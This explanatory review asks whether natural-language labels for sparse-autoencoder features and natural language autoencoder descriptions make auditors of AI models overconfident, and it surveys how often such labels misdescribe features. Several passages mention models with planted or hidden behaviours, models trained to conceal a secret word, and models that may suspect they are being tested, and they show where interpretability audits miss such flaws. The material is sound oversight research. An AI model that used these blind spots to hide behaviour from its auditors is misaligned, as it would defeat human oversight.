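# Do natural-language feature labels make human auditors of AI models overconfident?

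## What feature labels are and how overconfidence is measured

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of one component of a language model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, use software to split that activity into thousands or millions of components called features. They then usually have another language model write a label for each one. Two real examples are "dashboard" and "the word 'thorough'". Labels help auditors, who examine models for flaws or hidden behaviour, make sense of data that would otherwise be only numbers. Some auditors are now AI agents, which also read the labels.

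A label can also mislead, because someone who sees a feature named "deception" become active has a ready explanation of what the model is doing and may stop looking for another. The worry goes back at least to 2024, when the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this happens in practice by randomly assigning human auditors to work with or without feature labels and comparing how they did.

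### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Each position in the list is called a neuron. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of a free set of interpretability tools, explains that in practice a neuron is active for many unrelated things, rather than for one idea as researchers once hoped. Nobody can therefore tell which ideas the model is using by looking at its neurons.

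The project can work because a model uses only a few ideas at once. In Google DeepMind's example, a model will use the idea of relativity when someone asks about Einstein and the idea of eggs when it writes about omelettes, but it probably won't use relativity for omelettes. Researchers take advantage of this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active features at a time.

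*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a model that sorts news articles into four topics and represents each token by 768 numbers. The SAE has 6,144 hidden units, eight times as many, and only 8 of them may be active on any one token. Each active unit contributes a fixed pattern of 768 numbers multiplied by a strength, and training adjusts the patterns until the 8 contributions add up to something close to the token's original 768 numbers. Each unit is a feature. Its pattern is a direction in the model's internal activity, and its strength on a given token is its activation value.

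Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same at Anthropic for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In symbols, the SAE approximates the activations $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation value (never negative), and $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$, which pushes most activation values to exactly zero. The largest of the team's SAEs had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstruction was far from perfect. It accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of it lay outside anything the features could describe, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active at all over a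 sample of ten million tokens.

No one tells the SAE what to look for, and training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer to call these directions "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that researchers hope they match. Calling a direction a "feature", the more common term, blurs that difference a little, and giving it a name blurs it more.

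### How a feature gets its label

A person can label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active and writing down what they have in common. One example from Google DeepMind is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and most readers will guess "idioms" within seconds. But the 2024 Gemma Scope release alone contained more than 30 million features (many of which probably overlap), and labelling them by hand at one minute each would take about 250 working years.

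So language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a pipeline that is typical:

1. Run a large body of text (here ten million tokens) through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 excerpts on which the feature is active, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. Ask it for a concise description of the pattern.
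3. Give a language model the description and a fresh mix of excerpts, and have it predict which of them activate the feature. The better the predictions, the higher the label's score.

The team estimates that writing labels this way would cost about $200 per million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of the older model GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At these prices, there is little reason to leave any feature unlabelled.

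The choice of excerpts in step 2 affects how well the label fits the feature. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the top-activating examples, the texts on which the feature is strongest, are specific but fail to cover its weaker activations, while labels based on excerpts from the whole range can be too broad to mean much. For one feature in the news classifier, the strongest activations that Kerrigan and colleagues display are all on nuclear weapons, while the weaker ones are on troops, threats and international conflict in general. The label "nuclear weapons" would describe the strongest activations well but not the weaker ones.

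There are several ways to score a label. In the original method, simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This test is demanding. When OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored 0.8 or better, according to the survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less computation. In detection, the scoring model judges whether an excerpt as a whole activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test. One of their labels, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female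 presence", scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, which begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57.

When people rated how well labels for 81 features fitted the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These correlations are respectable, but a good score is still only weak evidence that a particular label is accurate. Feldhus and Kopf remark that human evaluation is comparatively rare in this field, which is a little odd because the labels are meant for people to read.

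More recent pipelines follow the same basic procedure with stricter tests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models from different developers each write one-sentence labels and test the other's on articles not used to write them. Some test excerpts are deliberately hard because the feature is inactive on them but a similar feature is active. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, have Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write labels of at most 20 words from 10 documents, then predict how strongly the feature will be active on 50. They keep only features whose predicted and true rankings correlate above a threshold, for instance 0.7. They also note that a label can pass any such threshold and still be wrong. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears anywhere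 else in the corpus, the incorrect label "Tom" gets a perfect score.

Almost all of these tests check only whether a label predicts *when* a feature is active. A faithful label, one that describes what the feature does in the model, should also predict how the model's output changes when someone strengthens or removes the feature. Auditors mostly care about these effects, but most of the labels they get are based on the inputs that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues also test whether labels predict effects, using a method they call intervention scoring, and find that the two kinds of score are slightly negatively correlated. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs make sense from their effects.

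### What an auditor sees

The best-known place to look at features is Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each one. One example is feature 20,156 of 131,072 in an SAE for the ninth layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model. Its page lists the words that the feature makes more likely (overwhelmingly variants of "dashboard") and less likely (such as "wine"). The page also gives the activation density, which shows that the feature activates on 0.003% of tokens, or about three in every 100,000. A full page also has the top-activating examples, with each token coloured by its activation value, and a box where visitors can try their own text.

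The label is at the top left of the page, where people look first. This feature has two labels, each written by a different language model. One is "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and the other is just "dashboard". If the feature became active in a conversation about car interiors, an auditor who had seen the longer label might suspect something strange, while one who had seen the shorter label would not. According to Neuronpedia, visitors can vote on labels or add their own. Some labels also have a score out of 100.

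Labels save reading, which is their declared purpose: with them, as Neuronpedia puts it, people can understand a feature quickly without going through its top activations. The site concedes that they are often wrong. But they also do something less visible. Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their labels, so the label helps to determine which pages an auditor ever opens. A misnamed feature may never come up. (The site also offers a search by running text through the model, which avoids this problem.)

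AI agents depend on the labels even more. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, gives its auditing agent a tool that runs 50 prompts through the model under examination and takes the 50 most active features at each token. A second language model then filters the results before the agent sees them. It discards features that look merely grammatical and drops any token whose active features do not form a coherent cluster, which it can presumably do only by reading the labels.

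People can work without labels, at least on a small scale. In SAEfarer, a tool built by Kerrigan and colleagues, users work out what each feature stands for from example snippets, activation values and charts of the classifier's mistakes. Five Ph.D. students each tried it for half an hour on the news classifier. They liked it overall, but they often wanted the whole article instead of a snippet, and some found that a feature did not behave as expected when they typed in test cases. People can discover through such tests that their guess about a feature is wrong, but a ready-made label makes it easy to skip this step.

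Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose audit reports that show each label beside the prompts that most activate the feature and a list of other models that use the same feature. They treat every machine-written label as a hypothesis to test on new examples and by intervening on the feature. Templeton and colleagues caution that even when a label is right, a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. For example, a deception feature should be active when a model summarizes a novel about a con man.

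### Finding flaws, being sure, and feeling that one understands

Suppose a developer has trained a model to slip recommendations for one brand of headphones into its answers. This is a planted flaw, which means it was added on purpose so that the right answer is known. An auditor notices an active feature labeled "product endorsements" and looks further. The label may change what the auditor finds, by drawing attention to the headphone recommendations. It may change how sure the auditor is of the verdict. It may also change felt understanding, the sense that something has been explained, whether or not the auditor can now predict or explain more than before. These changes don't necessarily occur together. For example, if a model has no flaw and was merely trained on a lot of advertising, the same label could make an auditor more confident that it is flawed.

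To measure overconfidence, auditors rate their own understanding (for example, "How well do you understand how this model treats brands?") and also take a test, such as predicting the model's next ten answers. If their ratings rise but their test scores don't, they only feel that they understand the model better.

The auditor judges each model flawed or sound and states their confidence, which is the probability that the verdict is correct. With two options, confidence runs from 50%, a guess, to 100%. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. For example, an auditor who is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

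Researchers also look at calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right at each confidence level, because averages can hide mismatches at individual levels. If an auditor gives ten verdicts with 50% confidence and gets eight right, then gives ten more with 80% confidence and gets five right, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%. Overconfidence is therefore zero on average, even though the auditor was less accurate on the verdicts given with more confidence.

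Accuracy has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how many of the models are flawed. If only one in twenty is, an auditor who calls everything sound will be right 95% of the time and find nothing. A better description needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that the auditor reports as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that the auditor reports as flawed. Detection sensitivity, or d-prime, combines them:

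$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. In the theory behind the formula, every model makes the auditor suspicious to some degree, and the auditor reports a flaw when suspicion passes some threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for flawed models and another for sound ones, with flawed models higher on average but the curves overlapping. D-prime is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. An auditor who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms, but d-prime does not change. A d-prime of zero means the auditor cannot tell flawed models from sound ones.

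### An example with 20 models

In this invented example, an auditor examines 10 flawed and 10 sound models without labels, then a comparable set of 20 with labels.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 flawed models) | 7 | 8 |
| False alarms (of 10 sound models) | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| d-prime | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Average confidence | 65% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 15 points |

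With labels, the auditor found eight flaws instead of seven but also accused one more sound model, so 13 of the 20 verdicts were correct both times (7 + 6 without labels, 8 + 5 with them). Counting only the flaws found would therefore make the labels look more helpful than they were. D-prime is $z(0.7) - z(0.4) = 0.524 + 0.253 \approx 0.78$ without labels and $z(0.8) - z(0.5) = 0.842 - 0 \approx 0.84$ with them. With so few models, a difference of 0.06 can't be distinguished from luck.

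About 0.8 of the one additional hit comes from the auditor's lower threshold for reporting flaws, and only about 0.2 from telling the models apart better. If d-prime had stayed at its old value of 0.78 and the auditor had only become readier to report flaws, raising the false-alarm rate to 50%, the hit rate would still have risen to about 78%.

The lower threshold would reduce accuracy more outside the laboratory, where flawed models are presumably rarer than one in two. If one model in ten were flawed and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 61% without labels and 53% with them. An auditor with labels who remained 80% confident would then be overconfident by 27 points.

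The rise in confidence from 65% to 80% would have been justified if accuracy had risen to match. With 8 hits and only 2 false alarms, the auditor using labels would have been 80% accurate, and d-prime would have more than doubled to 1.68. An underconfident auditor, who is 50% sure but right 65% of the time, would also be better calibrated if their confidence rose to 65%, even if they found no more flaws.

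## How often labels misdescribe the features they name

The harm from trusting labels depends on how often they are wrong. There is no single error rate, because a label can fit a feature's strongest examples and still be wrong about other texts, other languages or what the feature does in the model. Most of the measurements come from fairly small open models. Several also show how easily a wrong label can pass the standard tests, but that is not a measure of how many labels are wrong.

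### Labels that are too broad

A label needs more than the obvious check, which is whether it fits the texts or images on which the feature is most active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show why in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using an example with six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature in the example is active only on pets, so only on the first three images.

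| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of activating images that the label fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the feature. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either. "Animal" has perfect recall because all three activating images show animals. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that the label is too broad, because they fit it without activating the feature. Someone who checks only the top-activating examples never sees them.

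The team then tested 18 ways of scoring labels on components of vision and language models, in eight settings where they already had correct labels. They took each correct label, pretended that it also applied to an equal number of randomly chosen inputs, and checked whether its score fell. Recall did not fall for any component. The correlation between label and activation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of them. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had often computed correlations on a smaller sample, with half the inputs drawn from the most active ones and half at random, and on such samples the score fell for only 60% of components.

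A test that mixes activating excerpts with random ones usually misses labels that are too broad, because most features are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 100 excerpts out of 100,000, and its label fits those 100 and another 100 besides, so the label is wrong about half of the excerpts it covers. A test with 50 activating excerpts and 50 random others has only about a 5% chance of including any of the wrongly covered excerpts, so the label will get a perfect score about 95% of the time. Testers can avoid this by including near misses, as some newer pipelines do.

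Human ratings have often had the same weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that earlier studies of labels for vision models showed raters only the images that most activated the feature, so they too measured recall. Money was one obstacle to doing better, since having three people judge every image in a large dataset would cost about $600 per label. The team cut the cost of a whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and correcting statistically for raters' mistakes, which occurred about 13% of the time.

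An over-broad label usually gives an auditor false reassurance. If a feature labeled "deception" is active only on con men in novels, an auditor who finds it inactive throughout a conversation may conclude that the model isn't representing deception at all, even though the feature would have been inactive either way. A label that is too narrow causes false alarm instead. For example, the auditor worries when a feature labeled "nuclear weapons" becomes active, but the text is about troop movements.

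### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

A label can score highly even when the model has not learned the concept it names. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations of the randomized networks, and had another language model label 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of these labels were about as good as those for the trained network, though in the smallest models the trained networks scored clearly higher. Scores were close to chance in a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared, so the test was not simply easy to pass.

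A random network still turns different words into different patterns of numbers, and an SAE can pick those patterns out. A label like "the word 'thorough'" could therefore be accurate even for a network that can't write a sentence. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to be active on one or a few particular tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores don't capture this difference, so an auditor who takes a high score as proof that a model has learned to recognise something may only be looking at a property of the text.

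In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and either froze parts of the SAE at random values or forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. They tested SAEs for Gemma-2-2B (73,728 features) and Llama-3-8B (131,072 features). Labels for these constrained SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the 0.87 seems to come from the version in which directions could move somewhat. Those directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned.

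Their other experiment is more worrying for auditors. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A planted flaw that shows up in one conversation in ten thousand could easily have no feature of its own, and then no label would describe it, even if every label were accurate.

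### One label for many features

Even a correct label may apply to more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, in 18 different places in the two models. Their notes show that these features were not interchangeable, since one was active in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages.

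Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. A feature's label supplies 6.65 of those bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having to guess among about seven features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$).

The 82% figure is probably too high for features in general. Nearly all the common labels in this collection are about grammar, such as "promotes singular verbs" and "singular animate nouns", so the experts seem to have concentrated on features that were already similar. Their labels also averaged only three words, and longer labels would presumably be identical less often. McCann expects machine-written labels to be identical even more often than these, but did not test this. Labels that are similar but not identical can also leave an auditor unsure which feature is which, and with tens of millions of features, many labels must mean nearly the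 same thing.

Standard scores can't reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" could score quite well for all 101 features. McCann proposes a stricter test but did not run it. The test compares the labelled feature with each of the eight features most similar to it, using texts on which only one of the two is active. A language model judges which texts fit the label better. If the label is equally true of both features, the model will be right about half the time. With four pairs of texts for each comparison, this would cost roughly 32 times as much as an ordinary detection test.

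An auditor who searches for "flattery" and finds the first result inactive may believe they have checked the only flattery feature, when there are dozens. Shared labels can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Two auditors who both report an active "flattery" feature seem to confirm each other, but they may have looked at different features that do different things.

### Other languages and other wordings

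A label like "political leaders" implies that the feature is active on political leaders in any language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for features from Gemma-3-27B SAEs, which have 16,384 features per layer. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting between them doesn't change the words or their meaning.

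Karne selected features that were active both on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian version of it, and kept those whose labels were about content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
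| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. This is probably because the model saw little Serbian in training. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbs use the Latin alphabet more than the Cyrillic one.

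The gap between Serbian and the other languages is probably smaller than it looks, because Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian. That choice favours neither Serbian alphabet, so the comparison between the two is fairer. Karne also recorded only the features active at the last token of each sentence. A feature that was active on the skier's name but not at the last token would count as a miss, which may inflate all of these numbers.

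The labels on Neuronpedia don't mention any of this. An auditor who used a "violent content" feature to screen conversations might test it in English, see it work, and then wrongly assume that a Serbian conversation is harmless if the feature stays inactive. Even in English, rewording a sentence stopped 7–15% of the features from activating.

### What happens when someone strengthens a feature

Researchers can also use features to steer a model's behavior, by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as the model runs. A positive multiple strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Most labels are based only on inputs, but it is natural to expect that strengthening a feature will produce more of whatever its label names.

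Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe a feature whose label did not predict its effect. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, with an SAE of about 32,000 features. One feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model reminds the user that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature made disclaimers rarer, although the label suggests it would make them more common. Some answers took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength none contained a disclaimer.

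They may simply have broken the model, since the highest strength was nearly two thirds of the average length of the activations, and even at half that strength only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner results. When they suppressed it, the model stopped disclaiming and began to speak as a collective "we", in good English. However, they searched 50 more Qwen features and found no other clear case, partly because the text had usually degenerated by the time its style changed. These examples show that a label can be badly wrong about a feature's effects, but they don't show how often this happens.

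Other work suggests that labels often misdescribe their features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a study by Arad and colleagues, who found that features that score high for their inputs seldom score high for their effects on outputs. That fits the slightly negative correlation Paulo and colleagues reported.

Testing one feature at a time can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one had no visible effect on a recipe for tomato soup or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the model sometimes kept the grammar of the instructions but filled them with placeholder words, an effect nobody would guess from the labels. A strict automatic check found such outputs in 7 of 72 cases, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations just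 as far in random directions.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They succeeded in the basic cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble telling features on similar themes apart.

An auditor who relies on steering may wrongly clear a model. Suppose the auditor suppresses a feature labelled "deception", sees no change in the model's answers, and concludes that deception played no part in them. But the feature may have had little to do with producing deception, or other features may have compensated when it was suppressed.

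### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method does without a fixed list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes the whole activation at one token and produces a few short paragraphs about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce $h$. Training makes the squared error

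$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2$$

as small as possible, where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. It has two stages:

1. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text, and trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each piece. They trained the reconstructor to go from summary to activation. After this warm start, the pair could account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations.
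2. The two then train together. The verbalizer earns a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets closer to the original, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style of writing, so that people can still read the result. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance.

The team state that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) bases its criticism on this point. For example, an activation might be described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as showing that the model is deciding to soften bad news. An auditor cares about the decision, but the quoted words may be enough for the reconstructor. In that case, deleting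 the claim about the decision would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstructed numbers.

Successful reconstruction therefore shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This would probably not have happened if the Texas label had been wrong.

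Defenders of NLAs can point to tests of this kind that the text has passed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse (and "habit" to "house"), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but note that the steering confirmed the description, not the reconstruction score. That seems right, so an NLA's text needs the same outside checks as any other label.

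Such checks are hardest to find for the claims auditors care about most. NLA descriptions often suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. They do so more often in real tests than in ordinary conversations, and less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activation reflected only how artificial the prompt looked, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

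### Unsupported claims in the text

NLAs get many checkable facts wrong. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of its claims about particular people or things, and 24% of its claims about details. For example, one description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. An auditor can catch such an error by rereading the conversation. There are no comparable figures for claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody knows the right answers.

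The post also reports an experiment that comes close to directly testing Šekrst and Geld's argument. It used NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, Claude wrote false statements related to the text for the warm start. After full training, this NLA accounted for 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for a normally trained NLA. Yet when Claude judged its claims on 1,000 new texts, only 0.7% were plausible. The normal NLA's rate was 7.6%, down from 21% after the warm start, so training it to reconstruct activations had made its claims less accurate.

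A nearly worthless description can be enough to rebuild an activation because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA, trained using only the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, still accounted for 67% of the variance. The rest of the description, where an auditor would look for the model's thoughts, had contributed very little to the reconstruction.

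This was a small, older model, and the authors used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate, although it reconstructs activations less well (61%). Training also removes some kinds of useless text. When the authors added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training, because descriptions had a maximum length and repeating the same sentence used up space without adding information. The claims that survive therefore probably help with reconstruction, but a false claim on the right subject can help too.

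Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much the same when they deleted claims about the text one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the score has some connection with truth. But false claims on a related subject helped the reconstruction more than false claims on an unrelated one, the trends were noisy, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training.

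Comparing a natural language autoencoder (NLA) with another method doesn't settle which claims to believe. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave the same activations to an NLA and to an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The two answers shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could be true but incomplete, or either could be wrong.

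For now, the main remedy is careful reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" but warns that the explanations can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for general themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods before fully trusting it. They have also noticed that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

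*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes the more radical remedy of training the model under study so that claims about its activations are easier to check. The paper counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This definition deliberately leaves out whether the claim describes how the model then uses the activation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection would still apply even if the method worked perfectly.

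### The case for trusting labels

There is good evidence that many labels are right, and none of the above shows that most are wrong. When Karne checked a sample of the features that had missed sentences in other languages, their labels were largely accurate for their own top-activating examples. The features also responded to meaning. An English sentence and its reworded Russian translation shared 39% of their active features, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

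Interventions have also confirmed some labels, as with Texas and Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its normal maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues set out to test this demonstration and others.

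Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have had successes that anyone can check. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. That led Anthropic to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and the resulting text revealed the word for most of them.

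The subjects of these confirmed cases are mostly concrete, namely a state, a bridge, a language and a secret word. Labels like "deception" and descriptions of what a model suspects are much harder to confirm, and they are the ones auditors would most like to rely on. Researchers also tend to publish the demonstrations that worked. A fair guess is that labels for concrete subjects are right most of the time about the texts that most strongly activate a feature, and much less dependable about anything else.

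These studies measured how accurate labels are, but not what people believe after reading them. Some involved people, but only to judge images or check translations. If a feature misses a third of the sentences it should respond to, an auditor who expected it to catch them all was overconfident, but one who expected it to miss half was not. We therefore can't work out how overconfident auditors are from label error rates without also measuring what the auditors expect.

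## Experiments on how names change perception and categorization

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people see or hear the same things with and without names. Most of these experiments are about categorization, which *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) defines as "treating different things as the same". An auditor does this when deciding that 20 excerpts all show one pattern. The experiments use aliens, leaves and drum sounds instead of model features. Many of the names are nonsense words, so any effect they have must come from having a name, not from its meaning.

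### Learning with names that add no information

*Language Is Not Just for Talking* (Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, 2007) reports the best-known experiment, in which students imagined exploring another planet. On each trial, one of 16 aliens appeared, and the student moved an explorer towards it or away from it. One move was correct for aliens with a flatter base and a slight ridge on the head, and the other was correct for rounder, smoother aliens. A bell or a buzz told the student whether the move was correct. Some students then also saw the word "leebish" or "grecious" next to the alien. These names were redundant, because students could already work out the alien's kind from the sound.

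Kaicher (2025) reports in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’* that the second version of the experiment had 75 students in four groups. One group read the names, one heard them, and one got no names. The fourth saw the alien move up or down to show where it lived, which was as informative as a name but involved no words. Over nine blocks of 16 trials, both groups with names learned faster than the other two, with a medium-sized effect. But the experimenters had also told the students with names that earlier visitors found the names useful, and had told them to pay careful attention to the names, which may have made these students try harder.

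When Kaicher repeated this version online with 76 adults, names did not speed up learning. People who heard names were right about 5 percentage points more often than people without names, and people who read names were right about 4 points less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result for written names is more relevant here because feature labels are written. Kaicher thinks the online setting may explain the failure to replicate, since participants did worse than the original students. The analysis also treated each person's nine blocks as if they came from nine different people, which makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) also reports a failure to replicate, but it seems to describe the same experiment.

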